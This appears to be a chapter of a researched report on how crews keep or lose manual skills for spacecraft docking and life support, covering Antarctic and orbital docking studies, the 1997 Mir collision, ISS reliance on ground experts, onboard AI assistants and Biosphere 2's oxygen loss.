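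The experimenters expected a general decline but did not find one. On average, the five quantities were out of range for 3.0 per cent of the second test, down from 5.2 per cent in the first. Most of the improvement came from the hardest faults, which people had already faced once in the first test. On practised faults, time out of range rose, but only from 0.4 to 0.9 per cent. People misdiagnosed 18 per cent of faults at the first attempt, up from 13 per cent, but this change was not significant.

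Forgetting showed in how long people took to identify a fault, and it depended on their training. Those who had learned procedures averaged 131 seconds, up from 92. Those who had learned how the system worked averaged 113 seconds, hardly more than their original 109. A 40-second delay would be trivial in the slow build-up of carbon dioxide in a large room, but serious in a leak with ten minutes of reserve time. The groups were small, with ten people in one and seven in the other, but the comparison supports Bainbridge's view that operators need general understanding as well as set responses.

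The test conditions also favored the participants, who had a three-minute warm-up and a fault-finding guide at hand throughout. A habitat could provide both if the guide was still readable with the computers down and the failure left three minutes to spare. The participants also spent the eight months away from the task, whereas residents would see an automated system doing it every day. That might help them remember how the system behaves, but they might equally stop paying attention to it, as the volunteers with the constant monitor did within half an hour.

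## Docking practice in Antarctica and the 1997 Mir collision

Sauer and colleagues retested their trainees only once, after eight months, so they could not say how often people need to practise. Research on manual spacecraft docking comes closer to an answer because experimenters have varied how often people practised. Docking resembles a manual takeover of life support in that crews seldom do it, it needs fine control under time pressure, and it matters most when an automatic system has failed.

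### Steering a spacecraft by hand

Russian Soyuz capsules and Progress cargo ships have normally docked under the guidance of Kurs, an automatic radar system. A pilot who takes over has two hand controllers, one to turn the craft and one to move it forward, backward or sideways. Only another thruster burst can slow the craft, so a pilot who corrects too late or too strongly will overshoot, much like Bainbridge's inexperienced process operators.

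Crews also dock by hand when they have to move a capsule from one port to another. *Performance Assessment in the PILOT Experiment On Board Space Stations* (Johannes and colleagues, 2016) describes how the pilot backs away to 30 or 40 metres, steadies the craft, flies it sideways around the station while keeping it pointed at the hull, steadies it again in front of the new port, and closes in. Space stations change shape as modules arrive, which makes it difficult to keep an automatic program up to date for every route. Crews also need the skill when equipment fails. *Long-duration spaceflight adversely affects post-landing operator proficiency* (Moore, Dilda and colleagues, 2019) reports that Soyuz crews on their way to the International Space Station had twice switched off a faulty automatic system and docked by hand.

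### Practising every month or every three months

The SIMSKILL experiment put a Soyuz simulator in two Antarctic research stations, Halley VI and Concordia, to find out how long docking skill lasts. According to *SIMSKILL-VR* (Detrell, Lopez and Bosch Brugera, 2024), the final report of a follow-up project, the experiment ran from 2015 to 2019 and covered two winters at each station, with a control group in Stuttgart. Participants at Concordia flew the simulator at one of two intervals, according to ESA's *Soyuz simulator at Concordia* (2019).

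The pilots were station residents, and the equipment was partly improvised. A resident writing for an ESA blog described the Concordia simulator as a few screens and a car seat, with joysticks built into a small climbing frame, in a storeroom full of spare bedding. One colleague failed a docking and didn't understand why until the writer acted out the mistake with an empty glass.

Bruguera, Fink and colleagues (2021), in *Assessment of the effects of isolation, confinement and hypoxia on spaceflight piloting*, analysed more than 1,000 dockings by 69 people, about 15 each. People who refreshed their skill every month performed satisfactorily, but performance became unreliable when sessions were three months apart. Isolation and hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen in the body, made the loss of skill worse.

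Concordia stands at 3,233 metres, so its residents are short of oxygen throughout their stay, whereas Halley is close to sea level. Comparing the two stations helps to separate the effects of thin air from those of isolation, although their crews and winters also differed. The effect of the practice interval is harder to interpret. Over a nine-month winter, monthly practice means about nine sessions and three-monthly practice only about three, so the monthly pilots had more practice in total as well as shorter gaps. This hardly matters for drawing up a training timetable, but it matters to a community hoping that thorough training at the start would let it practise less often later, because the SIMSKILL results cannot show whether that would work. They also cannot show at what interval between one and three months performance begins to suffer.

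Cosmonauts seem to lose the skill on a similar timescale. In the PILOT experiment, five cosmonauts on the Russian space station Mir and 12 on the International Space Station (ISS) flew simulated dockings in orbit. Preliminary results from some Mir missions suggested that performance fell below safety requirements after a break of about 90 days. The average accuracy score was 0.875 on the ISS, where cosmonauts practised every month, and 0.634 on Mir, where they practised sporadically.

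Johannes and colleagues also changed other things between the two stations. The later cosmonauts flew five tasks per session instead of three, saw much more realistic images, and knew the simulator better before launch. The first Mir cosmonauts had barely seen it, because the hardware arrived when they were already in space. Scores on the final approach, the most critical phase, were fairly close, at 0.814 on Mir and 0.839 on the later station. The comparison is therefore weaker evidence for monthly practice than the difference in overall scores suggests.

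A more recent study suggests that monthly practice may not be enough. In November 2021, a crew began SIRIUS-21, an eight-month analogue mission in a sealed mock spacecraft in Moscow. Each person had trained for ten hours on a virtual-reality docking simulator. Detrell and colleagues scheduled eight sessions of three flights, 30 days apart, for the crew, which an injury had reduced from six to five. In *Spacecraft Docking Piloting Performance Assessment by Means of Virtual Reality and Eye-Tracking*, Bosch Bruguera, Lopez Bermudez and colleagues (2024) found that the crew's skills degraded anyway. They also found that situational awareness, a pilot's grasp of what the craft is doing, was critical to reliability.

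This need not contradict SIMSKILL, since a skill can decline and still be good enough. The SIRIUS crew was also very small, and it flew a different spacecraft to a different station. But a community that adopted monthly drills would be wise to score them rather than assume the interval is safe. The German Aerospace Center (DLR) included a docking task in an eight-day isolation study, which DLR's *A task during the study* describes as preparation for a 100-day study in 2026. The 100-day study would be long enough to test a three-month gap.

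### How fast skills fade in general

Psychologists have measured skill loss in hundreds of other tasks, from laboratory tracking to resuscitation. They usually express it as

d = (average score after the gap − average score at the end of training) ÷ standard deviation,

where the standard deviation measures how widely people's scores vary. A value of −1 is a large loss. It would take an average performer down to about the level of someone in the bottom sixth at the end of training.

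The best-known summary of research on skill loss is a 1998 meta-analysis by Arthur and colleagues. According to Tatel's *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay* (2023), they combined 178 results and found an average loss of 1.03 standard deviations after six months to a year without practice, and 1.27 after more than a year. They also found a loss of 1.01 within the first week, which seems implausibly fast for a practical skill, but their data included tasks such as memorising nonsense syllables. When Tatel repeated the analysis using only skills that involve physical action, the first-week loss in accuracy fell to 0.13, while the loss after six months to a year was 1.12.

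The newest meta-analysis, *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), draws on 1,344 results from 457 reports. Accuracy fell by 0.08 standard deviations for each month without use, and speed by 0.06. People lost half their training gains in accuracy after about six and a half months, and half their gains in speed after about 13 months. An operator who is out of practice may therefore still work quickly while making more mistakes.

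At these average rates, a three-month gap would reduce accuracy by only 0.24 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve and 7 per cent of newly trained people fall below the safe limit, that loss would raise the share to about 11 per cent, which is not a collapse in reliability. Probably either docking skill fades faster than average or the Antarctic residents had not learned it firmly. In both cases, a habitat could not safely base its practice schedule on an average over hundreds of unrelated tasks.

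People lose some skills faster than others. Arthur and colleagues found greater losses on mental tasks than on physical ones. Tatel found that people kept their accuracy better on real-world tasks than on artificial laboratory ones, and that even infrequent chances to perform a task slowed the loss. For life support, this suggests that the skill of finding a fault is more at risk than that of turning a valve. The cabin-air trainees in Hull fit that pattern. After eight months, some took longer to identify faults, but they still controlled the air well.

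Tatel also warns that published figures may understate the loss. People relearn a skill much faster than they first learned it, and many studies average several attempts made after the gap, so quick relearning hides a poor first attempt. This may help explain why 378 of the dissertation's 1,352 results showed better performance after the gap than before it, though most of those gaps lasted a week or less. Residents could use their first clumsy attempts as practice in a slow failure, but the outcome of a fast one depends on the first attempt, so a drill should record that attempt separately.

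Practice on one version of a task may also do little for another. In NASA's *How to train your astronauts* (2015), the research psychologist Immanuel Barshi says that very specific skills last a long time, while general ones decay much faster without continuous practice. Someone who has learned to type one seven-digit number very fast will still be fast at it much later, but no faster than a beginner at typing a different number. Residents who rehearse the same pump failure every month may become very good at handling only that failure.

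Barshi adds that high-risk industries tend to set their training requirements by consensus instead of specific research. *Training for Long-Duration Space Missions* (Pieters and Zaal, 2019), a NASA-funded review, identifies the same gap. It distinguishes initial training, refresher training and just-in-time training, which people do shortly before they need the skill. To plan refresher training, trainers would need a curve for each skill that relates performance to time without practice, and the review recommends research to develop these curves. Pieters and Zaal also ask how realistic a simulator has to be for the skill to last, which the use of a car seat at Concordia does not settle.

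### Eight astronauts and a winding road

People who come back from months in orbit have gone without practice, but they have also lived without gravity, slept badly and breathed air with extra carbon dioxide. To separate these effects, Moore and colleagues tested eight astronauts before and after about six months on the International Space Station. Twelve people on the ground took the same tests, also about 245 days apart on average, and nine others took them after 30 hours of sleep deprivation.

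One test simulated driving a car down a twisting mountain road. The astronauts spent 8.6 per cent of the time in the wrong lane before their flights and 25.6 per cent on the day they returned. The ground group went from 21.9 to 25.5 per cent and the sleep-deprived group from 11.7 to 13.3, but neither change was significant. The astronauts also became much worse at tracking a moving target while typing in codes, although they could still do the tracking on its own. They recovered on both tests within about four days. Moore and colleagues concluded that spaceflight itself had caused most of the decline.

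The fast recovery supports them, but the control for disuse is incomplete. Everyone in the ground group held a driving licence and could keep driving real cars during the gap, while the astronauts could not. The ground group's results therefore show that eight months away from this simulator does little harm to an everyday skill, but not that a rarely used skill such as docking would survive the same gap. The ground group had also driven faster and strayed out of lane more from the start, so the returning astronauts' lane-keeping was only about as bad as the ground group's had always been.

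A crew landing on Mars would face both problems at once, with rusty skills and bodies not yet used to gravity. Moore and colleagues recommended realistic refresher training in flight, shortly before landing. Residents of a settlement on Earth would face only the loss of skill from disuse.

### The Progress collision

On 25 June 1997 Mir's commander, Vasili Tsibliyev, was steering an uncrewed Progress cargo ship by remote control when it hit the station and punctured one of its modules. He had last trained for this task on a simulator four months earlier, just before his launch. The most detailed human-factors account is *Collision in Space*, by the NASA researcher Stephen Ellis.

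Russia turned to docking by hand to save money. The automatic docking system, Kurs, came from Ukraine, and every Progress used up one set of the equipment. After the Soviet Union broke up, Russia could no longer afford Kurs or rely on the supply. It already had a manual backup called TORU, which let a cosmonaut on Mir fly a Progress using hand controllers and a television picture from the approaching ship. Crews had used TORU for the last 200 metres, and mission control wanted to know whether it would work from much farther away.

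The first test, on 4 March, nearly ended in a collision. Controllers handed control to Tsibliyev at a range of eight kilometres, but the picture never appeared on his monitor. He steered the ship away using what the crew could see through the windows, and they guessed that it missed them by 30 to 200 metres. Engineers suspected that the Kurs radar had interfered with the video. They switched the radar off for the second test, in June, which left Tsibliyev without readings of distance or speed.

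He took over at six kilometres. The ship was approaching at about 6.5 metres a second instead of the planned 5, and he had to judge this from the size of Mir's image against a grid on the screen. Because the size of an image is inversely proportional to distance, Mir's image would grow by 7.0 per cent in the first minute at 6.5 metres a second, and by 5.3 per cent at 5. To notice the excess speed early, he would have had to see a difference of less than 2 per cent in the size of a small, blurred shape. Ellis estimates that even in good conditions a person can't detect changes in speed smaller than about 5 per cent.

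The camera looked down on Mir against moving clouds, and Tsibliyev later told NASA that the station "looked very similar to the clouds below it." When his crewmates needed to measure the ship's distance with a handheld laser, they could not see it through a window. Tsibliyev realised that the ship was coming in too fast only when it was about 250 metres away, roughly a minute before impact. He braked continuously and tried to steer past the station, but the ship struck the Spektr module at about 3 metres a second.

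Air began to escape, and the crew had an estimated 28 minutes before the pressure would fall to 550 mmHg, the level at which they would have to abandon the station. The flight engineer, Aleksandr Lazutkin, had seen the ship hit Spektr, so they did not have to search for the leak. They had to disconnect or cut the cables running through the open hatch before they could close it. They sealed the module about 11 minutes after the collision, with the pressure at about 690 mmHg.

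Closing off Spektr saved the air, but the collision had left Mir spinning and short of power, with its computer and instruments out of action. To stop the spin, the crew and ground controllers needed to know its rate, so the American astronaut Michael Foale held his thumb up to a window and estimated it from the movement of the stars. He and Lazutkin radioed the figure to Moscow, where controllers fired the station's engines to slow the rotation.

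### How much was lack of practice to blame?

RSC Energia, the company responsible for Mir, mainly blamed Tsibliyev. In a statement for the company that September, published by Cowing (1997) in *Valery Ryumin's comments at the STS-86 FRR (Flight Readiness Review)*, Ryumin said that the commander had braked too late, had failed to cancel the ship's sideways drift, and had continued the approach when he should have put safety first. Energia had an obvious interest in this conclusion, and it issued its findings before a separate official committee had finished its review. But Ryumin also admitted that managers on the ground had been too reassured by Tsibliyev's good results in preflight simulations, and had been wrong to agree to leave the flight engineer out of the operation.

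His good simulator results are some evidence that his skill had faded, because he performed badly four months later, after a gap longer than the three months that made SIMSKILL's pilots unreliable. He had some practice during that gap, though. In February he docked his own Soyuz by hand after the automatic approach went slightly off line, according to Spacefacts' *Resident Crews of the Mir*, and in March he used TORU. Colleagues considered him one of the best TORU operators.

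Part of the problem may have been a skill he had never fully learned. The flight plan aimed the ship about a kilometre behind Mir instead of at the station as usual, and Ellis thought he might have lacked recent practice in that procedure. After the accident, other cosmonauts tried similar approaches in a simulator. Some missed the docking target and some hit the station. Only one braked in time, partly by ignoring the instructions. This suggests practice alone would not have been enough, but many of the simulations used an unbalanced ship that was harder to control than the real one.

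Tsibliyev was also exhausted. In four months of fire, coolant leaks and power cuts he had taken two days off, and he had slept badly for the last two weeks. His pay depended partly on completing planned tasks. According to Moore and colleagues, he had asked to leave a sleep study because he was so short of sleep, and mission control had refused. Fatigue could explain slow recognition and a poor last-minute decision as easily as lack of practice could. Simulations after the accident indicated that in many cases the ship would have missed the station if he had made a different avoiding manoeuvre or none at all.

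Ellis does not rank the causes. The missing instruments and the planning behind them probably mattered most, because they explain the late warning even if Tsibliyev had lost no skill. A working range reading would have revealed the small excess of speed even to a pilot who was out of practice. Without it, a freshly trained pilot would still have had to detect that excess in a poor picture. Managers had removed the range reading and then repeated a test that had already nearly caused a collision. Lack of practice is more likely to have mattered in the last minute, when Tsibliyev knew about the problem and had to choose a manoeuvre quickly.

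Mir's crews later got plenty of practice at repairs. Serious failures became much less common between May 1997 and January 1999, and Ellis thought this experience was probably one of the reasons, along with a better supply of spare parts and fewer people relying on the life support.

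## The space station's reliance on experts on the ground

After the 1997 collision, Mir's crew estimated how fast the station was spinning and controllers in Moscow fired its engines. On the International Space Station, people on the ground do an even larger share of such work. More than 80 experts monitor its systems each day and have over 600 years of combined experience with them, or about seven and a half years each, according to Buckland, Parisi and colleagues in *NASA'S Identified Risk of Adverse Outcomes Due to Inadequate Human-Systems Integration Architecture*. Astronauts spend an average of 300 hours in simulators before launch, according to NASA's *Risk of Inadequate Systems Operations Support*, and in orbit they usually cannot see the data the experts watch.

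If the ground fell silent, the crew's main problem would therefore be skills they had never learned, which refresher training cannot restore.

### The cooling loop that ran too cold

The station sheds its heat through two external loops of ammonia, A and B. On 11 December 2013, software shut down the pump in loop A because the loop had become too cold to run safely. Six alarms sounded in the first minute and more than 30 in the first half hour. Wu, Parisi and colleagues (2024) reconstruct the response from NASA's records in *Determining Simulation Fidelity Necessary for Evaluating Onboard Vehicle Capabilities and Crew Roles*.

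Controllers said they were dealing with the fault and told the crew to carry on with the day's work. If the pump stayed off, about half the station's equipment could overheat, because loop B could not carry the whole load. But if it ran, the cold ammonia could freeze and break a heat exchanger, which would let toxic ammonia into the cabin. Within minutes some controllers began restarting the pump, while others worked out which equipment to move to loop B and which to switch off.

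About half an hour after the shutdown, controllers realised that the loop was still too cold. They had commanded a valve to bypass the cooling completely, but it had jammed. They moved the valve to different positions and watched how the loop responded, while engineers went through its history and manufacturing data, which existed only on the ground. Over the following week they tried heaters, other valves and switching the pump off and on again.

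None of this restored normal cooling, and astronauts eventually replaced the pump module on a spacewalk. By then, four shifts of operators and engineers had worked around the clock for 12 days, according to *Effects of Communication Delay on Human Spaceflight Missions* (Parisi, Panontin and colleagues, 2023). The crew's only manual task on the first day was to help switch off some equipment in the evening. Until the repair, a failure in loop B would have left the station with no cooling.

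### The oxygen generator

The 2010 fault involved more manual work by the crew. On 5 July the American oxygen generator shut down because of a high-voltage failure in its cell stack, the part that splits water into hydrogen and oxygen. The station then depended on the Russian generator, Elektron.

Engineers on the ground first considered running the damaged unit as it was, but they worried that its membranes might leak hydrogen into the oxygen and cause a fire or explosion. They also found that earlier water samples from the generator had been more acidic than expected. After two days of analysis, they decided to flush the generator's water loop and replace the failed unit with a spare already on board.

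The crew set up the equipment for the flush, and controllers ran it remotely. Partway through, a power switch tripped and the generator shut down again. Controllers tried several times to restart it, then told the crew to go back to their normal work. Engineers found from the generator's data that its software had stopped it because of a "math fault", which they traced to unusual sensor readings during the flush. The flush succeeded the next day. Once the engineers judged that the fault was unlikely to recur, the crew replaced the unit.

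The crew did the plumbing, but people on the ground had made every important decision. Some of the clues were physical, and a crew working alone would have to interpret them. Wu and colleagues list two: moisture that appeared when someone disconnected an oxygen hose, and a flush that ran more slowly than it should. Someone could follow the written procedure perfectly without realising that either was abnormal.

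Without Elektron, four people in the 400-cubic-metre room described earlier would have had about eight days before oxygen fell to 16 per cent, so there was time for two days of discussion. The cooling fault, by contrast, needed a response within minutes.

### Forty minutes for an answer

A radio signal takes up to 22 minutes to travel between Earth and Mars. If d is the one-way delay and w is the time that experts need to prepare a reply, the number of questions a crew can ask in turn within a time margin M is at most

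k = M ÷ (2d + w).

If a signal takes 20 minutes each way and experts need 20 minutes to prepare a reply, one exchange takes an hour. In a leak with ten minutes of reserve time, no answer would arrive in time. Carbon dioxide takes three and a half days to reach 2 per cent in the same room, so the crew could ask 84 questions one after another, which is plenty for most repairs. When the Sun blocks the signal for two or three weeks, the crew can't consult the experts at all during that period, however much reserve time they have.

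Wu and Vera (2020) argue that Mission Control is especially important as a safety net in about the first hour after an event. Delay therefore does the most harm early in a fast failure, when experts on the ground can help most.

Parisi and colleagues worked through on paper how the first two hours of the 2013 fault would have gone for a crew of four on the way to Mars. The first advice from Earth could not have arrived until 40 minutes after the shutdown. By then in the real event, controllers had restarted the pump and found that this was not enough. On the Mars craft, one astronaut would restart the pump while a second checked each step, as controllers do, and the other two would decide which equipment to switch off. All four would also be sorting through about 30 alarms and keeping Earth informed.

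The crew would also have to test the valve, because controllers would not send commands to a craft whose state they knew only from 20-minute-old data. Parisi, McTigue and colleagues point out in *How Can 4 Astronauts Do the Jobs of 80 Experts?* that this could easily go wrong. If the astronauts assumed that the valve had moved as commanded, they would think the loop was safe while it circulated dangerously cold fluid. The researchers describe a scenario in which the crew gets everything right in time, but they call it optimistic.

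Much shorter delays may cause trouble too. During the Apollo 13 emergency, controllers believed they had 18 minutes of power left to start up the lunar module and transfer the navigation data to it, which normally took about 20 minutes. They shortened the procedure as they went, reading out steps and answering questions from three astronauts. Parisi and colleagues think this conversation might have broken down with the round-trip delay of 5 to 14 seconds expected on future Moon missions. This is a judgement, because no crewed mission has yet worked with a delay of more than about three seconds.

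### NASA's account of the risk

NASA tracks about 30 risks to people in space. One is, in essence, that a crew with less help from the ground will be unable to keep its craft working. NASA rates this risk as high for Mars missions and for stays of more than 30 days at the Moon. Buckland and colleagues divide the response to a failure into four steps, much like those of a manual takeover. Experts on the ground dominate all four steps today. Some of the needs in the table come from McTigue, Parisi and colleagues, who interviewed astronauts and system experts and observed how engineers resolve faults.

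| Step | On the station today | What a distant crew would need |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Experts on the ground watch the data | The same data on board, and software that picks out unusual readings |
| Diagnose | Engineers form and test explanations, and the crew makes checks when asked | Engineering records, decision aids and the means to test a system safely |
| Decide | Engineers compare options, knowing that a cargo ship can bring parts | Ways to repair a component instead of replacing a whole unit, and perhaps to make parts |
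| Act | The crew often pauses mid-procedure for advice | Procedures written for people working alone, training just before a task, and equipment that is easy to reach and repair |

Faults that needed urgent diagnosis by ground experts have occurred on the station about 1.7 times a year on average, and three to four times a year when it was new. If such faults arrive at random at a steady rate r, the chance of at least one during a time t is

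P = 1 − e^(−r × t).

For a six-month journey, this gives a 57 per cent chance of at least one such fault at the station's average rate, and 78 to 86 per cent at the rates of its early years. Over a whole mission of 900 to 1,200 days, the average rate would mean four to six such faults. A Mars craft would be smaller than the station and have fewer parts to fail, but it would also be new, and the station's fault rate was higher in its early years. On ten of the 11 crewed Apollo missions, the astronauts relied heavily on experts on the ground to deal with a significant fault.

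It is harder to say how a crew's ability to cope would change during the mission. In *Risk trade-space analysis for safe human expeditions to Mars*, Valinia, Folta and colleagues (2023) expect training to fade and spare parts to run out, while the crew learn more about the craft by dealing with problems. Mir's crews seem to have learned this way. Valinia and colleagues also studied a faster trip of under 400 days, which would reduce the number of failures by a factor of two to three, but the crew would still face the delay and the lack of resupply. They sketched their risk curves from judgement rather than fitting them to data.

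The failure rates come from real missions, but most of the argument about Mars comes from a small group of NASA researchers who have worked through past faults on paper and who say better tests are needed. Wu and colleagues surveyed the facilities used in NASA-sponsored research and found that most imitate the isolation and confinement of space but not its complex operations. Only the station's own training facility had highly realistic flight-control software. An earlier study of communication delay on the station had to avoid difficult tasks for safety reasons, and live data continued to reach the ground throughout.

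### Crews without an expert to call

The best controlled evidence on losing expert help comes from medicine. *Crew Autonomy During Simulated Medical Event Management on Long Duration Space Exploration* (Yule, Robertson and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which 16 three-person crews each handled four medical emergencies in a spacecraft simulator. The researchers randomly assigned crews to work with or without remote support from a flight surgeon. All the crews had checklists.

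Crews supported by a surgeon gave better care, completed more checklist tasks and shared information better. They also reported less mental demand and time pressure. Crews without a surgeon did not begin treatment significantly later, and measurements of heart rhythm and brain activity showed no clear difference in mental load. Yule and colleagues concluded that checklists are necessary but not sufficient for a crew working alone.

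If that result carries over to life support, a good manual would not fully replace the experts who helped write it. It may carry over only partly, because treating a patient takes different skills from tracing a jammed valve. The experiment also compared support with no support, whereas a Mars crew would get delayed advice. If an illness or leak developed slowly, that advice might still provide much of the benefit.

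NASA's longest recent Mars simulations should provide more direct evidence. In the Crew Health and Performance Exploration Analog (CHAPEA), crews of four volunteers live for 378 days in a 160-square-metre habitat in Houston. During the first mission, which ended in July 2024, controllers delayed messages by up to 22 minutes, according to Aerospace America. Flying's *378 Days of Solitude* reports that the planned hardships included equipment failures. NASA's own account, *Voyagers of Mars*, lists equipment repair and maintenance among the crew's accomplishments.

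The second mission ended on 31 October 2026. *Crew emerges from Mars habitat simulation after yearlong test* (Whitt, 2026) gives communication delays of 26 to 44 minutes, presumably for the round trip. The crew said astronauts on Mars would need to be good at fixing things themselves, but that the psychological challenges would be harder.

None of these accounts records how many failures occurred, how long repairs took or how often a crew had to wait for advice. They are evidence that four people can live with such a delay for a year. They do not yet show whether the volunteers in Houston, who could leave at any time, could have handled something like the 2013 cooling fault.

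### Putting the experts on board

One remedy would be to replace the distant experts with software in the habitat. Wu and Vera (2019), in *Supporting Crew Autonomy in Deep Space Exploration*, call this idea "MCC in a box", after the Mission Control Center. They expected that only some of the centre's capabilities would fit on a spacecraft. They also thought that the software of the time could solve only problems similar to earlier ones, and that people would remain far better at new ones for the foreseeable future. The second objection is weaker now, because current AI models can work through many new problems.

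The case for onboard AI is strong when the crew would otherwise have nobody to ask. Mission Control staffs 22 kinds of console around the clock in three shifts. Four astronauts working the same three shifts would have one or two people on duty to cover all 22. No training programme could give four people the experience of 80 specialists, and those four also have to grow food, do research and sleep. An AI could monitor all the data at once and store records like the valve history that only the ground had in 2013. It would also keep working when the Sun blocked the signal from Earth.

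*Toward Evidence-Driven Human-Agent-Robot Teaming for Earth-Independent Anomaly Triage* (Lopez-Francos, Shalal and Gallagher, 2026) describes a prototype from October 2026 that shows what such a system might look like. The prototype is based on a false alarm on the station in January 2015. The alarm indicated that toxic ammonia was leaking into the cabin, so software stopped the ventilation and the crew took shelter in the Russian section. Controllers traced the alarm to a faulty data-handling unit, and switching the unit off and on again cleared it.

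In the demonstration, made-up spacecraft data triggered the same kind of alarm. A language model gave the crew possible explanations through a small desktop robot and prompted them to report any irritation, haze or odd noises. Separate software ranked three explanations: a real leak, a faulty reading and a harmless disturbance in the cooling system. A wheeled robot drove to a mock equipment rack, photographed it and returned a simulated reading of no ammonia, which moved the faulty reading to the top of the list. After the crew gave permission, ordinary software reset the mock unit. The language model could request evidence but could not operate the craft, and nobody could treat the cabin as safe until an independent measurement found no ammonia.

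All the AI models ran on a local computer, so the system did not need a link to Earth. It completed the whole sequence, but with a mock fault and a simulated gas reading. Lopez-Francos and colleagues say they have shown only that the parts work together, not that the system improves diagnosis or human performance. Evidence from similar tools is mixed. The assistant Daphne-AT helped students resolve faults faster but made no clear difference to trained crews.

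Even a prototype that performed very well would leave the crew as dependent as before. They would get answers in seconds instead of 40 minutes, but they still wouldn't have the knowledge themselves. They might even end up knowing less, because they would no longer have a reason to study the fault while waiting for an answer.

An onboard computer used in place of Mission Control could also fail along with the habitat. Mission Control has its own power and cooling, so the 2013 fault did not affect the people working on it. An onboard computer produces heat, so it would have been one of the machines considered for shutdown. It would also depend on the craft's sensors and data units, one of which set off the 2015 alarm.

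Ordinary reliability figures can understate this problem. Suppose an AI is unavailable 1 per cent of the time. If its failures are unrelated to the habitat's, it will be unavailable in one emergency out of a hundred. But if a fifth of emergencies also cut off its power, cooling or data, it will be unavailable in about one out of five. Designers can reduce that share by giving the AI its own battery, cooling and sensors, and by keeping a second copy in another part of the habitat. This adds mass, but probably much less than carrying more people would.

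Requiring the crew's permission helps protect against an AI that acts on its own, but it is less effective against a wrong diagnosis, as the Berlin experiments showed. In the prototype, the AI also chooses which evidence to collect next, so an astronaut who never questions that choice may not practise the hardest part of the work.

A crew could hand over some of the experts' work to automation and do the rest itself. Continuous monitoring is the best candidate for automation, because four people could not do it even with perfect training. The crew could keep a role in diagnosis, because there are few urgent faults each year. For slower faults, they could write down their own explanation before seeing the AI's, which would take a few minutes, give them practice and leave a record of how often they were right.

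Lopez-Francos and colleagues suggest future trials in habitats such as CHAPEA to measure diagnostic accuracy, workload, trust and the quality of decisions. Researchers could also use those trials to check for skill loss by switching off the AI without warning late in the mission.

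## Biosphere 2 and BIOS-3, sealed habitats tended by the people inside

Every day, the residents of two sealed habitats on Earth did by hand much of the work that space station crews leave to automatic systems and mission control. Eight people lived in Biosphere 2, in the Arizona desert, from September 1991 to September 1993. Crews of two or three lived in BIOS-3, in the Siberian city of Krasnoyarsk, for up to six months at a time in the 1970s and 1980s. Plants or algae renewed the air in both places, so the residents kept it breathable largely by farming. Their daily practice did not prepare them for every fault.

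### Farming the air in Biosphere 2

Biosphere 2 enclosed 1.28 hectares and about 180,000 cubic metres of air, with a rainforest, a savannah, a small ocean and a farm under glass. It had plenty of machinery, power from outside, instruments that monitored the air continuously, and a support team beyond the walls. But the residents spent about a third of their time growing, harvesting and processing food, according to Nelson, Dempster and colleagues (1994), in *Atmospheric Dynamics and Bioregenerative Technologies in a Soil-Based Ecological Life Support System*.

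In the first year, the Biosphere 2 residents produced 6.6 tonnes of food, more than a third of it sweet potatoes and bananas. Conventional pesticides would have poisoned such a small volume of air and water, so they fought pests with soap, sulphur, predatory insects and crop rotation. They still went hungry, and the botanist Linda Leigh recalled in the Associated Press article *Food Shortage Fed Tension in Biosphere 2* that some residents deliberately served uneven portions to see who would take the biggest.

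Carbon dioxide needed constant management. Plants absorbed it by day, while plants, soil and people released it at night, so the level swung by 500 to 600 parts per million (ppm; 10,000 ppm is 1 per cent) every 24 hours. The level also rose in winter, when there was less light. It averaged 2,466 ppm in December 1991 and 1,060 ppm in June 1992.

To limit carbon dioxide in the dark months, the residents of Biosphere 2 cooled the habitat at night, stopped making compost and disturbed the soil as little as possible. They pruned plants that would regrow quickly and stored the cuttings dry so that they would rot slowly. They also kept the savannah and desert growing for longer than usual.

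They also had a chemical scrubber designed by one of the residents, Taber MacCallum, who described it from inside the habitat in *Biosphere 2 Oxygen and other Questions* (1993). Sodium hydroxide absorbed carbon dioxide from the air, and lime then turned it into limestone. In summer the residents could heat the limestone to release the gas for the plants. The scrubber removed 100 to 200 ppm a day, but a dull day could add 300 to 400, so it could not have controlled carbon dioxide levels without the gardening.

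The combination worked. In January 1993, during the second winter, carbon dioxide averaged 3,500 ppm and was falling by 80 ppm a day in sunny weather with the scrubber switched off.

### Where the oxygen went

Oxygen made up 20.94 per cent of the air when the residents closed the doors and 16.04 per cent on 8 September 1992, a decline that Nelson and colleagues called "unanticipated". By January 1993, 16 months after closure, it had fallen to about 14 per cent. Mark Nelson, one of the residents, compares this to being on a 15,000-foot mountain (about 4,600 metres). The habitat stood at 3,900 feet, where the air is already a little thin.

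The instruments had recorded the fall in oxygen from the start, but nobody could explain it. MacCallum wrote that about 12,000 kilograms were missing. At NASA's rate of 0.82 kilograms per person per day, the eight residents would have breathed only about 3,200 kilograms in 16 months, even if the plants had returned none of it. The scrubber accounted for about a fifth of the loss, because the limestone it produced contained oxygen that had once been in the air.

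Soil microbes were the obvious suspected cause of the oxygen loss, because they use up oxygen and give off carbon dioxide as they feed on organic matter. The builders had laid soil up to five metres deep so that the ecosystems could mature over decades. It held about 540 tonnes of organic carbon, compared with roughly 100 kilograms of carbon in the air. Microbes could have used up 12,000 kilograms of oxygen by consuming less than 1 per cent of the soil's carbon.

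But they should also have released about one molecule of carbon dioxide for every molecule of oxygen they used. Oxygen was falling by an average of 140 ppm a day, yet carbon dioxide was not climbing at the matching rate of nearly 1,000 ppm a week.

MacCallum described two leading theories. In one, iron or other compounds in the soil were taking up oxygen directly, much as metal rusts. In the other, microbes were producing carbon dioxide that then turned into calcium carbonate, the main ingredient of limestone, somewhere in the soil. The team was testing similar soil in small chambers and studying the isotopes of carbon and oxygen for clues.

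The second theory was half right. Jeff Severinghaus and Wallace Broecker of Columbia University, working with colleagues, traced the missing gas to the building's bare concrete, which contains calcium hydroxide:

Ca(OH)₂ + CO₂ → CaCO₃ + H₂O.

Hawkins (2023), who develops software that simulates the habitat, recounts their conclusion that the soil was using more oxygen, and the concrete absorbing more carbon dioxide, than expected. Their paper appeared in January 1994, more than two years after closure and four months after the residents had left. MacCallum had designed his scrubber to turn carbon dioxide into limestone using lime, but while he lived in the habitat he did not know that its concrete was undergoing essentially the same reaction on a much larger scale.

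The concrete kept carbon dioxide down, which hid the fault, much as Bainbridge warned an automatic controller can. It also protected the residents. If all that carbon dioxide had stayed in the air, its concentration could have passed 2 per cent within about five months, although the plants would have taken up some of it.

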